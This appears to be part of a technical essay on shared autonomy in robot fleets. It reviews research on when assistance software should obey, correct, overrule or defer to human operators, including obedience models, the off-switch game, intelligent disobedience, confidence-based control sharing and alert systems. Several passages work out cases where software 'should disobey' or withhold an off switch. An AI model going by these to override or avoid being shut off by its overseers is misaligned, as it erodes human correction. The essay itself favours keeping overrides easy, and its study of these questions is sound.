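To reach 10, the software has to calculate an intervention's value itself. Suppose it has inferred R from the operator's driving, which keeps well clear of hazards. It can then score each robot as the simulated operator in Scaled Autonomy did, by how much the operator's driving would add to the robot's total reward. Near the hazard the total would rise from 2 to 12, and near the health pack from 5 to 9, so the scores are 10 and 4. The operator wanted the right things but gave the robot near the hazard a score of 3 because they wrongly expected it to earn 9 by itself.

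It matters that R came from the driving. If the software had inferred R from the operator's choices among robots and treated those choices as noisily rational, it would have concluded that health packs were worth more and sent the operator back to the health pack.

Now suppose the robot near the health pack is blocking a doorway, and keeping the doorway clear is worth a further 8 points to the operator, which brings the true value of intervening there to 12. The inferred R has no term for blocked doorways because the driving recordings never included one.

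| What the software does | Average gain if R is complete | Average gain if R omits the doorway |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys an operator who glances at four robots | 3.8 | 6.4 |
| Copies φ | 4 | 12 |
| Recomputes the values from the inferred R | 10 | 10 |
| Best possible allocation | 10 | 12 |

Compared with copying, correction gains 6 points if R is complete and loses 2 if it isn't, so the software should correct the operator unless the probability that R is incomplete is above 75%. But if the doorway were a fire exit and keeping it clear were worth 80 points, the software should correct the operator only if that probability were below 7.5%. The software can't look up the value of something missing from R and, given the limits on inferring R, a record of choices can't by itself show that nothing is missing.

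### Why an assistant with the right model beats obedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares obedience and correction mathematically. In each round of the model, a person orders a robot to take an action, and the robot either obeys or takes a different one. Both want the same reward, which is a weighted sum of the action's features. The person knows the weights, θ, but sometimes orders the wrong action. The robot must infer the weights from the orders.

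They define obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order, and the *autonomy advantage* as the extra reward it earns by using its own judgement:

Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(ordered action)]

The best robot averages the possible values of θ, weighted by their probability given the orders so far, and takes the action with the highest reward under that average. It could also choose to always obey, so if its model is right, its best policy has at least as high an expected reward as obedience, and Δ is never negative. With a perfectly rational person, the best policy is to obey, because each order is the best action under every θ that could have produced it. With anyone else, the robot can eventually get a higher expected reward by sometimes disobeying.

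Suppose rescuing a robot from a crowd is worth 2 points more than rescuing one from a kerb, or the reverse, and the software starts with even odds on which is true. The operator knows that crowds matter more but chooses noisily, with a β of 0.5, so they order a kerb rescue by mistake 27% of the time and lose an average of 0.54 points per order. Each order multiplies the odds that its kind of trouble matters more by e, or about 2.7. After seven orders for crowds and three for kerbs, the odds favour crowds by 55 to 1. If the next order is for a kerb, the odds fall only to 20 to 1, so the software should disobey. As orders accumulate, disobeying the mistaken ones recovers nearly all of the 0.54 points.

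Milli and colleagues also ran simulations with ten features and ten possible actions. The more erratic the simulated person was, the larger the robot's advantage eventually became, but the longer that advantage took to develop, because erratic orders are weaker evidence. The robot obeyed less and less, until it followed only orders for the best action.

These results assume that the person's errors are independent. If the orders came from the operator who scores health packs above hazards, a robot that assumed noisy rationality would overrule the rare orders for the hazard. It would gain 4 points, the same as if it had copied φ. It would gain 10 only if its model included the operator's false belief about the robots.

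### What a wrong β does

In theory, the best robot starts from a prior over θ. A robot that needs less computation has no prior and uses the *maximum-likelihood* estimate, the weights that make the recorded orders most probable. Milli and colleagues proved that this second robot takes the same actions whether or not it assumes the correct β.

β has meaning only relative to the units of utility. If the software assumes a β five times too small, it will estimate weights five times too large, but they will still rank the actions in the same order.

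The Bayesian robot lacks this protection, because β determines how quickly the orders outweigh its prior. Suppose the prior favours crowds by 9 to 1, and the operator orders three kerb rescues. With the correct β of 0.5, these orders multiply the odds in favour of kerbs by 20, which puts kerbs ahead by 2.2 to 1, and the robot obeys. If the robot assumes a β of 0.1, the same orders multiply the odds by only 1.8. Crowds stay ahead by 4.9 to 1, and the robot overrules an operator who is probably right.

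The maximum-likelihood robot is also more obedient at the start. It follows a person's first order as long as some set of weights would make that order the best one, whereas a robot with a prior may refuse. (Engineers have to cap the size of the weights, because the estimate would otherwise grow without limit after a single order.) For both reasons, Milli and colleagues suggest that maximum likelihood may be the better choice in practice, although it is inferior in theory. But it tolerates a wrong β only if β is wrong by the same factor everywhere, so an operator who is careful at kerbs and careless in crowds could still mislead it.

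### Missing features and a test for them

Milli and colleagues then gave the simulated robot the wrong list of features. When the list included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it should have, but it still did better than a blindly obedient robot and eventually reached the full advantage. When features were missing, it obeyed less than it should have and could serve the person worse than a robot that always obeyed.

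For example, an operator may usually prefer hazards but order a health-pack rescue whenever the robot there blocks a doorway. Software without a doorway feature treats these orders as occasional slips and overrules the operator in exactly the cases where the order mattered. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few.

They also propose a test based on the maximum-likelihood robot's obedience to first orders. The robot first obeys every order for a set number of rounds. For each order, it computes the weights it would have inferred from that order alone and checks whether the order is the best action under them. If the features are right, almost every order should pass this check. If the share that passes isn't close to one, the robot keeps obeying indefinitely. Otherwise, it starts to use its own judgement.

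Suppose the software describes each robot only by how late it is, and three robots are 5, 15 and 30 minutes late. Whatever weight the software gives to lateness, the best choice is either the latest robot or the least late. If the operator orders the middle one, the description must be missing something. If four of the first ten orders are like this, lateness can explain only 60% of the orders, so the software should keep obeying.

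In the simulations, a trial period of ten orders improved the robot's results when features were missing and did no harm in the long run when they weren't. However, the test can fail to detect a missing feature. If the choice is between a hazard and a health pack, and each has its own weight, then some set of weights explains any order. The software would pass the test and begin correcting the operator, even though it still had no term for the doorway. A very careless operator could also make software with complete features fail the test, but that mistake is less worrying because the software then obeys.

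### Proposing a correction and waiting

Software can also propose a correction and let the operator decide. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed a robot that can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and give a person the chance to switch it off. The robot is uncertain about the plan's value to the person, U, and switching off is worth 0. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

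E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that the person lets the plan go ahead.

Suppose that moving the operator to another robot has a 60% chance of gaining 4 points and a 40% chance of losing 5. If the software makes the move at once, it gains 0.4 points on average. If it waits for the operator's approval, and the operator is perfectly rational, only good moves are approved and the average gain is 2.4 points. If the operator judges correctly with probability q, the average gain from waiting is 4.4q − 2, which is better than acting at once if q is above 55%. But if the software's estimate that the move is good is already 95%, waiting is better only if the operator is right at least 94% of the time.

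Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also show that if designers make a robot less certain than its evidence warrants, it defers more but achieves less for the person. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of uncertainty and irrationality, and shows that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

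In the original off-switch game, the person can judge the plan on its value, but an operator with twelve robots may not have looked at the one in question. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, found that when each side has information the other lacks, the best joint strategy sometimes requires the machine not to defer, even to a perfectly rational person. Allowing limited communication can make the machine defer less. So a brief alert about the robot won't necessarily justify leaving the decision to the operator.

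### Judging reliability during a task

All these calculations require an estimate of how reliable the operator is. Software can estimate β while the operator works, but a low value may mean either that the operator is making a lot of mistakes, in which case the software should help more, or that they are doing something sensible that the software doesn't model, in which case it should help less.

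Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, adopt the second interpretation. Their system estimates a separate β for each goal it knows:

β̂ = tk / [2(λ + extra cost)]

Here t is the number of timesteps so far, k is the number of dimensions in the robot's action, and λ comes from a prior that favours small values of β. The extra cost is the cost of the operator's route minus that of the best route to that goal, assuming the rest of the journey is perfect. The operator's share of control is 1/β̂ for the most probable goal, capped at 100%.

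Suppose an arm has seven joints and ten timesteps have passed, so tk/2 is 35. If λ and the extra cost add up to 7, β̂ is 5 and the operator keeps 20% of the control. If they add up to 70, β̂ is 0.5 and the operator has full control.

Ordinary goal probabilities would not show that every known goal is wrong. Suppose the operator's inputs have a probability of one in a million if the operator wants the cup, and one in a hundred million if the operator wants the block. The inputs fit neither goal well, but Bayes' rule still gives the cup a probability of 99%. The researchers saw this when they moved a simulated arm towards an object that was not on its list of goals. A system that shared control according to goal probability would soon have taken over completely, while the one based on β̂ would have left the person in charge.

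In a study with 11 people and a simulated arm, the confidence-based system did about as well as an older blending method when the person's goal was on the list. For two tasks whose goals weren't on the list, it led to smaller errors (p = 0.005) and less effort (p = 0.0005), because the older method kept pulling people towards the wrong object. After five demonstrations of each new task, the system could assist with those too. But a very noisy operator with a familiar goal can look like someone with a new one, as Zurek and colleagues acknowledge, and would then lose the system's help when they most needed it.

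The 2026 system by Genua and colleagues gives the operator more control when the operator's goal is less certain. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the goal probabilities, scaled from 0 when one goal has a probability of 100% to 1 when all the goals are equally probable. The scaled entropy is the weight on following the operator's commanded position, and the remaining weight goes to moving towards the probable goals. With six goals, a probability of 90% for one and 2% for each of the others gives a scaled entropy of 0.27, so the machine's plan has a weight of 0.73.

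Twenty people used this system to pick items from a box and took 4.4 seconds per item, compared with 11.2 and 24.7 seconds for two older methods. But all the items were on the system's list. If someone reached for an unlisted item, the entropy could fall towards zero while the system was wrong, which is the problem Zurek and colleagues set out to avoid.

Results can help distinguish a bad choice from an unfamiliar one. In *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models*, Costen, Rigter and colleagues infer whether an operator is alert or tired from how well the operator's work turns out. In one example, a drone has to take a good photograph at each of four places. An attempt succeeds 90% of the time with an alert human pilot, 30% with a tired one and 60% with the autopilot. Suppose the system estimates an 80% chance that the pilot is alert, and the pilot's next photograph is bad.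 That chance falls to 36%, and the pilot's expected success rate falls to 52%, so the autopilot should make the next attempt.

In simulations, the method used less petrol than one that assumes every pilot tires after a fixed number of tasks. It depends on accurate success rates and on quick, clear results. A bad photograph is obvious at once, but it may take several minutes to learn that the operator of a fleet helped the wrong robot.

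Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, estimate how likely the operator is to override the machine, which is easier to observe. They derive a threshold for when human intervention is worthwhile. In a task of holding a small drone at a set height, their method incurred a lower penalty than leaving either the person or the machine in control throughout.

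### Operators who misjudge the machine

Some operators know what they want but misjudge what the machine will do. In a *level-k* model, each player assumes the other player reasons one step less than they do, and responds accordingly. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) uses this idea to model five possible operators. The simplest acts as if the machine gave no help. The software computes the best assistance for that operator, then the best human response to that assistance, and so on.

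During the task, the software works out which of the five best fits the real operator. At the end of each short interval it simulates what each one would have done, starting from the measured state and using the assistance it really gave. The gap between the predicted and measured movement, added up over the interval, is the residual ρ. The software updates a running total S for each candidate j and turns the totals into probabilities:

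S(j) ← λS(j) + ρ(j)

P(j) = exp(−βS(j)) / Σ exp(−βS(i))

Here λ is a *forgetting factor* between 0 and 1, and a value below 1 gives older evidence less weight. β controls how strongly the residuals affect the probabilities, and does not measure how rational the operator is. If β is 1.2 and three candidates have totals of 1, 2 and 4, their probabilities are 75%, 23% and 2%.

The software then picks the assistance with the lowest expected cost across all the candidates, counting both the next interval and an estimate for everything after it. When the costs are quadratic and the software approximates motion over each interval as a straight line, the best assistance depends only on the average of the candidates' predicted inputs. A single formula then gives the result, so the software can repeat the calculation many times a second.

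On a standard control problem, this response had a total cost of 112, compared with 188 for responding only to the most probable candidate and 155 for averaging the responses stored for each candidate. It reduced the machine's effort by about 80% or more relative to these alternatives, but increased the simulated operator's effort by 4% and 8% respectively. These figures come from one starting position. In a second simulation, with a two-jointed arm, the software correctly identified the main type of operator, but its confidence grew slowly. After a minute, it gave a weight of 36% to a candidate that actually accounted for 83% of the operator's behaviour.

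Ascencio Trejo and colleagues tested the method only on simulated operators, whose behaviour came from the same five candidates the software chose among. The task's goal was known and fixed. They also set λ to 1 in every experiment, so the software never discounted old evidence, and the results don't show whether it could adapt to an operator whose behaviour changes.

The method would not detect an operator whose scores are wrong, because all five candidate models assume that the operator knows the true costs, and they differ only in what the operator expects of the machine. Their probabilities always add up to one, so the software would treat a misguided operator as whichever candidate came closest. One possible safeguard is to check the residuals themselves, because if all five stay large, none of the candidates matches the operator.

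### Proposals that the operator will accept

Software that knows how an operator errs may be able to improve their decisions without overruling them. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, model an AI that proposes each action and a person who either lets it go ahead or overrides it. Overriding takes some effort, c. In the version they tested, the person overrides when

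V − Q(a) > c

where V is the value that they expect from their own best action and Q(a) is the value that they expect from the proposal. The AI doesn't know c or the person's biases at the start, and infers both from when the person overrides it.

In one simulation, a person has asked a driverless car to take them to a vegan restaurant, but is tempted by a doughnut shop once it is close. If the penalty for overriding the car is 0.2 or less, they always take the wheel and stop for a doughnut. If it is 0.4 or more, the car can drive straight past the shop. In between, the car learns to take a detour that avoids the shop and is two steps longer, because saving two steps isn't worth the effort of overriding.

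The same approach could help the operator who undervalues hazards. Suppose they lose 1 point by overriding a proposal. They would still override a proposal to help the robot near the hazard, because they score it 2 points below the robot near the health pack. But they would accept a proposal to help a third robot that they score at 4.2. If helping that robot is really worth 8, they gain twice as much as they would have without the proposal.

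In another task, the researchers gave the simulated person the right model and the AI a wrong one, and the AI learned to behave better from the person's overrides. This is a good reason to keep overriding easy. Making the override button slow to use could get the hazard proposal accepted, but it would also make it harder for the operator to object when the software had left out the doorway.

Persuading the operator can take more time or attention than it saves. Çelikok and colleagues describe a rover whose sensors can measure rocks accurately from a distance. Its operator wrongly believes the sensors are poor and wants to drive up to every rock. The rover could repeat each measurement until the operator was convinced, but that might take longer than visiting the rocks. In a fleet of twelve robots, explaining why one needs help takes the operator's attention away from the other eleven.

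### Who should have the final say

The case for overruling an operator is strongest when the software can detect a danger that the operator can't. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) is modelled on a guide dog that refuses to lead its handler into traffic. The person can tell which actions reach the goal, but can't tell harmful actions from harmless detours. The assistant can tell all three apart, and can block an action but not replace it. If a safe route exists, the best strategies lead to the goal, and the assistant blocks only harmful actions.

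Blocking an action requires much less information than choosing a better one. Software that stops an operator from driving a robot into a canal only needs information about the canal, but to send the operator to a different robot, it needs to account for how much the operator values each rescue. Hornig and Mirsky reward the assistant for preventing harm and not for reaching the goal, so it can benefit from a *safety trap*, a set of states in which the pair can avoid harm indefinitely without making progress. For example, software could keep a delivery robot safe by holding it back at every crossing, but the robot would never deliver anything. Their analysis also assumes that the assistant always identifies harm correctly and that the surroundings don't change.

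The main reason to leave the final choice with the operator is that they may care about something the software omits, and an override is often the only sign of it. Milli and colleagues think robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should lean towards obedience while their models are imperfect. That still seems right, because no later method for judging an operator can reliably distinguish a mistake from an unfamiliar but sensible aim.

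A guaranteed share of control is weaker than a final say. *Context-Aware Adaptive Shared Control for Magnetically-Driven Bimanual Dexterous Micromanipulation* (2026) describes a system for handling microscopic objects that always leaves the operator at least 10% of the control. The system's motion is a weighted average of the operator's and the machine's commands. At that minimum, if the operator gives an equal and opposite command, the tool still moves in the machine's direction at 80% of full speed. To hold it still, the operator's command would have to be nine times as strong as the machine's. An operator with a stop button has more authority, even if the machine does all the steering.

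Designers can also require the software to try a milder response before it overrules anyone. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) describes a five-step procedure in which a robot may propose another plan or ask for clarification, and overrides a command only if necessary to prevent harm. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) argues that a refusal is meaningless unless the machine can give considered reasons for it, and that people should be able to override some refusals but not all.

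In a fleet, the software could reasonably switch the operator automatically when φ and the recomputed values favour the same robot, since the operator would probably have chosen that robot if they had seen it. If the two disagree by a lot, the software could show the operator both robots with a short reason, such as how often robots fail near that hazard when left alone. It should do this sparingly, because participants in the pilot by Swamy and colleagues tended to find highlighted suggestions confusing. An operator who had overrated the robots could then change their mind, while one who still chose the health pack could say that the doorway was blocked, so the engineers would know which feature to add.

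## Choosing the form of assistance by measured results

Copying an operator and correcting one both depend on a model of what the operator wants or how they err. Engineers can rely less on such a model by trying several forms of assistance and keeping whichever gives the best results. They then don't have to assume that the operator's scores are optimal, but someone still has to choose a measure of success.

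### Offering only the better options

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, describe a system in which an AI agent removes the options it rates poorly and a person chooses among the rest. The agent gives every option a value, such as a Q-value. The software rescales these values so that the best option gets 1 and the worst gets 0. It always offers the best option, and it also offers any option a for which

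q̃(a) + W ≥ 1 − ε

Here q̃(a) is the rescaled value and W is a small random boost. The parameter ε sets how much freedom the person keeps. At ε = 1 they can choose any action, and at ε = 0 they can choose little except the agent's highest-valued action.

In one fleet, help is worth 10 points near a hazard, 4 near a health pack and nothing elsewhere. If the agent knows these values, it rescales them to 1, 0.4 and 0. With ε at 0.1, the software offers only the robot near the hazard, so an operator who overrates health packs can't act on that mistake. With ε at 0.7, it also offers the robot near the health pack, and the operator chooses that one.

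Now suppose that the robot near the health pack sometimes blocks a doorway. Helping it is then worth 12 points, but the agent has no information about doorways. If this happens a fraction d of the time, an operator who always goes to the health pack averages 4 + 8d points with the wider choice and 10 with the narrow one. The wider choice is better only if d is above 75%. But an operator who goes to the health pack only when the doorway is blocked averages 10 + 2d with the wider choice, so for them it is always at least as good. Engineers can choose the better ε by comparing the results at each setting, without finding out which kind of operator they have.

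### Searching for the best ε

The search treats each value of ε as an option in a bandit problem. It starts by splitting the range from 0 to 1 in half and having people do the task with ε set to each half's midpoint, 0.25 and 0.75. It then drops any interval whose average result is too far below the best, splits the remaining intervals in half, and tests each new interval more times than before.

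This works only if similar values of ε give similar results, which is why the random boost is used. The boost makes the probability of offering an option with a value of 0.4 rise smoothly with ε, whereas without it the option would appear suddenly as ε passed 0.6.

Straitouri and colleagues prove a limit on how fast the average result can change with ε, but the limit is loose. With their settings, it allows a slope of about 1.6 million times the largest reward available in one step. They instead ran the search assuming a slope of at most 150. The search found the best ε in their data, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it would elsewhere.

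### The wildfire game

To test the system, the researchers had 1,600 people each play ten rounds of a game about fighting a forest fire on a ten-by-ten map. At each step, the player puts out one burning tile, while the fire spreads at random from the other burning tiles to adjacent healthy tiles. A burning tile left alone burns out after three steps. The AI agent was a neural network trained to estimate Q-values. The game faded out the tiles that the system had ruled out.

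At the best setting, with ε around 0.1, the average reward was 29.65% higher than for people playing alone and 2.31% higher than for the AI playing alone. Each tile that catches fire adds −1 to the reward, so players with the system lost roughly 30% fewer tiles than people playing alone. The AI by itself would have lost about 28% fewer, so most of the improvement came from the AI.

The benefit of keeping a person involved is therefore the 2.31%. The difference from the AI alone was statistically significant (p = 0.01), and results were also better than the AI's at several other values of ε. But the researchers used the same games to find the best ε and to measure its benefit, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. The players also had the same map as the AI, so they could add only better judgement. An operator who can see a pavement may have information that the software lacks, which could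 make their contribution larger but would also make removing the option they wanted more harmful.

### What the method has to measure

The method works without a model of the operator, whose choices can be biased, random or dependent on everything that has happened so far. It needs a list of separate options, a total score for every trial, and many trials. One search that Straitouri and colleagues illustrate had a budget of 30,000 games, which they had to draw repeatedly from the 16,000 that people had played. A single operator could never supply that many, and if engineers pool trials from several operators, they get the ε that suits the group.

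The researchers argue that a person using the system should do at least as well on average as either the person or the AI alone, since the search includes giving the person full freedom or almost none. This holds only for the reward the system measures. In the wildfire game, the researchers chose that reward, and a player who cared most about saving one corner of the forest would have had no way to tell the software.

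In the fleet, if the measured reward omits blocked doorways, the software will credit the operator with 4 points instead of 12 for clearing one. The search will then favour a small ε and remove the option. Measuring results avoids assuming that the operator's scores are right, but it doesn't solve the problem of missing features.

Using one ε everywhere is another limitation, which the researchers acknowledge. An operator may need more freedom near doorways than on an empty street.

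### How many options to offer

A menu can be too long even if every option on it is good. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) derive a best length. They want machines to increase people's power, meaning the range of goals people can reliably achieve, without inferring which goal a person has.

Suppose that a menu has k options and each achieves a different goal. The goal the person wants is worth 1 to them and the others are worth 0. A noisily rational person then picks the right option with probability

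p = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

Their power, in bits, is the logarithm of a sum over the k possible goals:

power = log₂(k × p^ζ)

The parameter ζ is above 1 and sets how much weight the measure gives to reliability. Suppose one person can achieve either of two outcomes with certainty, and another can attempt any of four, each with a half chance of success. The sum is 2 for the first person and 4 × (½)^ζ for the second. The sums would be equal at ζ = 1, but at ζ = 2 the second is 1, so the first person has more power.

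A longer menu raises k but lowers p. Setting the derivative of the power to zero gives 1/k = ζ/(e^β + k − 1), and therefore

k* = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

which the designer rounds to a whole number:

| β | ζ | Best number of options | Chance that the person picks the one they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 60% |
| 3 | 2 | 19 | 53% |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 83% |

Heitzig and Potham (2026) argue on formal grounds in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that 2 is a natural value for ζ. This seems much too low for an operator rescuing robots because, whatever β is, it makes the menu so long that a careful person gets what they want only slightly more than half the time. Those odds may be acceptable when a wrong choice is easy to undo, but a designer who cares about each rescue would choose a larger ζ.

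The formula still assumes a β, and its answer is very sensitive to that value. If the operator's β is 2 and the software assumes 3, it will offer 19 robots instead of 6, and the operator will pick the right one 29% of the time. The formula also treats every slip as independent, so it gives no protection against an operator who always picks the top item.

The researchers tested their wider approach in a small simulated world, where a robot learned to fetch a key and unlock a door for a person, but they did not test menu lengths on people. Engineers could do without β by trying menus of three, six and twelve robots and comparing the results, much as in the search for ε.

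### Asking the operator to confirm

Confirmation is another way to reduce slips. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who chooses between two actions and picks the wrong one 10% of the time. The machine acts only when several choices in a row agree, and otherwise starts again. If two choices must agree, the machine takes the wrong action in 1.2% of cases, and if three must agree, in 0.1%.

Each confirmation takes time, which limits how many are worthwhile. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the 2025 paper recommends two confirmations and the 2026 paper recommends one. The 2026 formula gives a lower number because it also counts the time spent on the final, successful round.

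These figures assume independent errors, so they don't apply to a mistaken choice that the operator means to make.

### When advice is worth giving

Software can also propose an action and leave the operator to accept or reject it. *From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) models the proposal, the operator's evaluation of it and the resulting action as separate steps. An operator who accepts the proposal carries it out themselves if the machine is giving advice, whereas the machine carries it out if it is seeking authorisation. In both cases, an operator who rejects the proposal does what they would have done without it.

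If the person accepts with probability ρ, the value of making the proposal is

V = ρ × V(accepted) + (1 − ρ) × V(rejected)

In the paper's example, a person and a robot can cross one of three bridges. Each bridge gives an immediate reward, which depends on who crosses, and possibly a later one:

| Bridge | Immediate reward if the person crosses | Immediate reward if the robot crosses | Later reward | Chance of the later reward |
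|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 80% |
| 2 | −15 | −40 | 150 | 99% |
| 3 | −15 | 20 | 112 | 90% |

The person is short-sighted and multiplies later rewards by 0.2, while the robot multiplies them by 0.99. Left alone, the person takes bridge 1, for a value of 15 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 10 = 16.6. The robot takes bridge 3, for a value of about 120. In the best plan, the robot advises bridge 2 and the person crosses it, for a value of −15 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 150, or about 132.

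If the person is attentive and accepts this advice 95% of the time, giving it is worth about 126, which is better than full automation. If they are inattentive and accept it 20% of the time, giving it is worth about 40. Advice is better than full automation only when the person accepts it at least 90% of the time.

The calculation uses the robot's discount to value the outcome when the person accepts the advice, and the person's discount when they reject it. Using the robot's discount in both cases changes little, since the value at 20% acceptance becomes 45 and the threshold becomes 89%. Using the person's discount in both cases changes the conclusion. Bridge 2 is then worth only 14.7, less than bridge 1, so following the advice would be a slight mistake by the person's own standard. Whether the advice helps therefore depends on whose discount the designer uses to measure success.

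The two acceptance rates are also assumptions. In a simulated version of the task, Shekhar and colleagues calculated the chance of acceptance at five levels of attention, based on how far ahead the person looks at each level. Just above bridge 2, the chance that the person would accept advice to cross rose from 47% at the lowest level to 86% at the highest. The best advice was to cross only at the two highest levels, and to move left at the other three. Software that plans for the person's reaction may do better with a modest proposal than with the one that would be best if accepted, like the driverless car that takes a short detour to avoid the doughnut shop.

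Engineers could measure acceptance rates directly from a fleet's log. But comparing the results of accepted and rejected proposals would be misleading, because operators presumably accept the better ones. To compare advice with automatic switching, engineers would have to assign each at random to similar situations. Swamy and colleagues reported no acceptance rates for their highlighting pilot.

### Learning when a robot should request help

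An operator who is busy elsewhere can't accept or reject anything until alerted. The simplest alert uses a fixed rule, such as notifying the operator when a robot has stopped. But a stopped robot may be about to free itself, or may be somewhere the operator can't help.

Jiang and colleagues trained an alert system on the results of earlier interventions, using records of 134 simulated missions in which a robot explored tunnels. A neural network estimates the long-run value of alerting the operator and of letting the robot continue without help. During training, the network also learns to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after an intervention.

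If an alert brings help and the robot then explores new ground, the system earns a reward of

1 + 10 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

where Δ is the newly explored area. If help brings no progress, the reward is −1. An unanswered alert earns +1 if the robot stays stuck and −1 if it gets moving anyway.

This reward hardly distinguishes between useful and very useful help. Any progress earns at least 6, an area of 5 earns 10.9, and no area can earn more than 11. The reward is good enough for deciding whether one robot should request help, but would be a poor guide to which of twelve robots needs it most. Jiang and colleagues leave fleets of robots for future work.

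Unlike many alert systems, this one accounts for the possibility that an operator's help won't work. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), which supplied the data on how people intervene, describes earlier search-and-rescue missions in which some interventions were unnecessary or harmful. If operators' help usually fails in a certain kind of place, the system can learn not to request it there.

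In the physical test, 20 people supervised a four-legged robot exploring an outdoor area while also checking the objects it had detected. Each did one ten-minute session without alerts, one with a fixed rule and one with learned alerts:

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Share of alerts that led to help and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
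| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The improvements in explored area and workload were statistically significant against both alternatives. Recovery after an alert took 11 seconds instead of 14, but this difference was not significant, and participants trusted the robot about equally in all three conditions. Most participants were novices, so the results are weaker evidence about experienced operators.

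An intervention can seem helpful when the robot was about to recover anyway. To check for this, the researchers replayed 40 simulated situations with and without help, and the robot explored 7.7 m² more with help. So the help made a difference, at least in simulation, where the operators always responded immediately.

The designer again chooses the measure of success. An operator might send the robot back to look more closely at a possible casualty, which explores no new ground. The system would count this as failed help and learn not to request such help.

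### Dividing operators among robots

When several robots need help at once, software has to choose which one gets it first. The Whittle index rule of Dahiya and colleagues bases this choice on costs and success rates, not on the operator's internal utility.

A simple case shows how the index can differ from an operator's instinct. Suppose that a stuck robot costs C per timestep until an operator frees it, which happens with probability p in each timestep that they spend on it. Once free, it costs nothing more. With a discount of γ, never helping costs C/(1 − γ). If using the operator carries a penalty of λ per timestep, helping until the robot is free costs (C + λ)/(1 − γ(1 − p)). The index is the penalty at which the two are equal:

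λ = γpC / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9, the index is 9pC. A robot with a C of 4 per timestep and a 20% chance of getting free has an index of 7.2. One with a C of 1 and a 90% chance has an index of 8.1, so the operator should help it first and then spend as long as necessary on the other. An operator who always goes to the most urgent robot would help them in the wrong order.

The software calculates each robot's index separately, so computation grows only in proportion to the number of robots. The method requires *indexability*, meaning that raising the penalty for using the operator's time never makes it worthwhile to help in a situation where it wasn't before. Dahiya and colleagues give conditions that engineers can check for each robot separately. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (2026), a review of these methods, lists other uses, including sending repair crews to failing machines,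 where the index rule was also close to optimal.

The rule doesn't require operators to be skilful, because their failures already lower the measured success rate. But Dahiya and colleagues assume that all operators are identical and that the rates are known. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) instead assigns failures to operators according to their skills. For example, a remote operator can't move a cable off the floor, however good they are at driving. Separate rates for each operator would capture these differences, but would take longer to measure and would become outdated as operators got tired or learned.

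### When several agents share one person

Ranking robots separately can fail when they compete for the same person's attention, as Wang and colleagues showed with AI agents. In their model, each agent does office work, such as choosing suppliers, but lacks a piece of information. In each period, an agent can either search old records for the information or do work that doesn't need it, and it can also submit a question to the person. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

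Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the information. If there is a 60% chance that they contain it, and each search finds it half the time when they do, the first search has a 30% chance of success. After five failures, the next search has only a 2% chance. The paper's example assigns a penalty of 0.1 to each search, 1 to each answer and 1 to each period of waiting, and the person is available half the time. An agent that has finished its other work and submitted its question should keep searching while the person is away, and stop after five failures.

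An agent with other work to do can be right to ask sooner, because the answer may arrive while it works. In another example, adding one unit of work raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. Letting agents withdraw questions they have since answered themselves can also lead the person to answer more questions while lowering the total cost. The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of a help system. The lower workload and larger explored area in the robot study are better evidence for learned alerts than the drop from 17 alerts to 11.

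To coordinate the agents, Wang and colleagues first calculate what each task would cost if it had the person to itself. For every pair of tasks, they then add the extra cost of sharing the person:

estimated cost = Σ V(i) + Σ Δ(i,j)

In the simplest case, both tasks need an answer and have no other work left. The less urgent one then waits for an extra turn, so Δ is the lower of the two delay costs divided by the chance that the person is available. If the delay costs are 4 and 1 and the person is available half the time, Δ is 2. In each period, the software picks the plan with the lowest total of immediate and estimated future costs.

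The researchers tested this method on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks. Its cost was 0.07% above the optimum on average and 1.87% above it in the worst case. Its cost was also 18% lower than that of always asking about the most urgent task, 29% lower than that of searching once and then asking, and 31% lower than that of asking in random order.

Little of this saving came from coordination. A version that ignored the cost of sharing had an average cost only about 1% higher, so treating tasks separately usually does little harm when there are three or four. The harm grows with the number of tasks. With 48 tasks, the full method's cost was 12% lower than that of the version that ignored sharing.

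The method also tolerates moderately wrong estimates. When the software's estimate of the person's availability was 20 percentage points too low, its average cost was still within 0.74% of the optimum, though its worst-case cost was 10% above the optimum.

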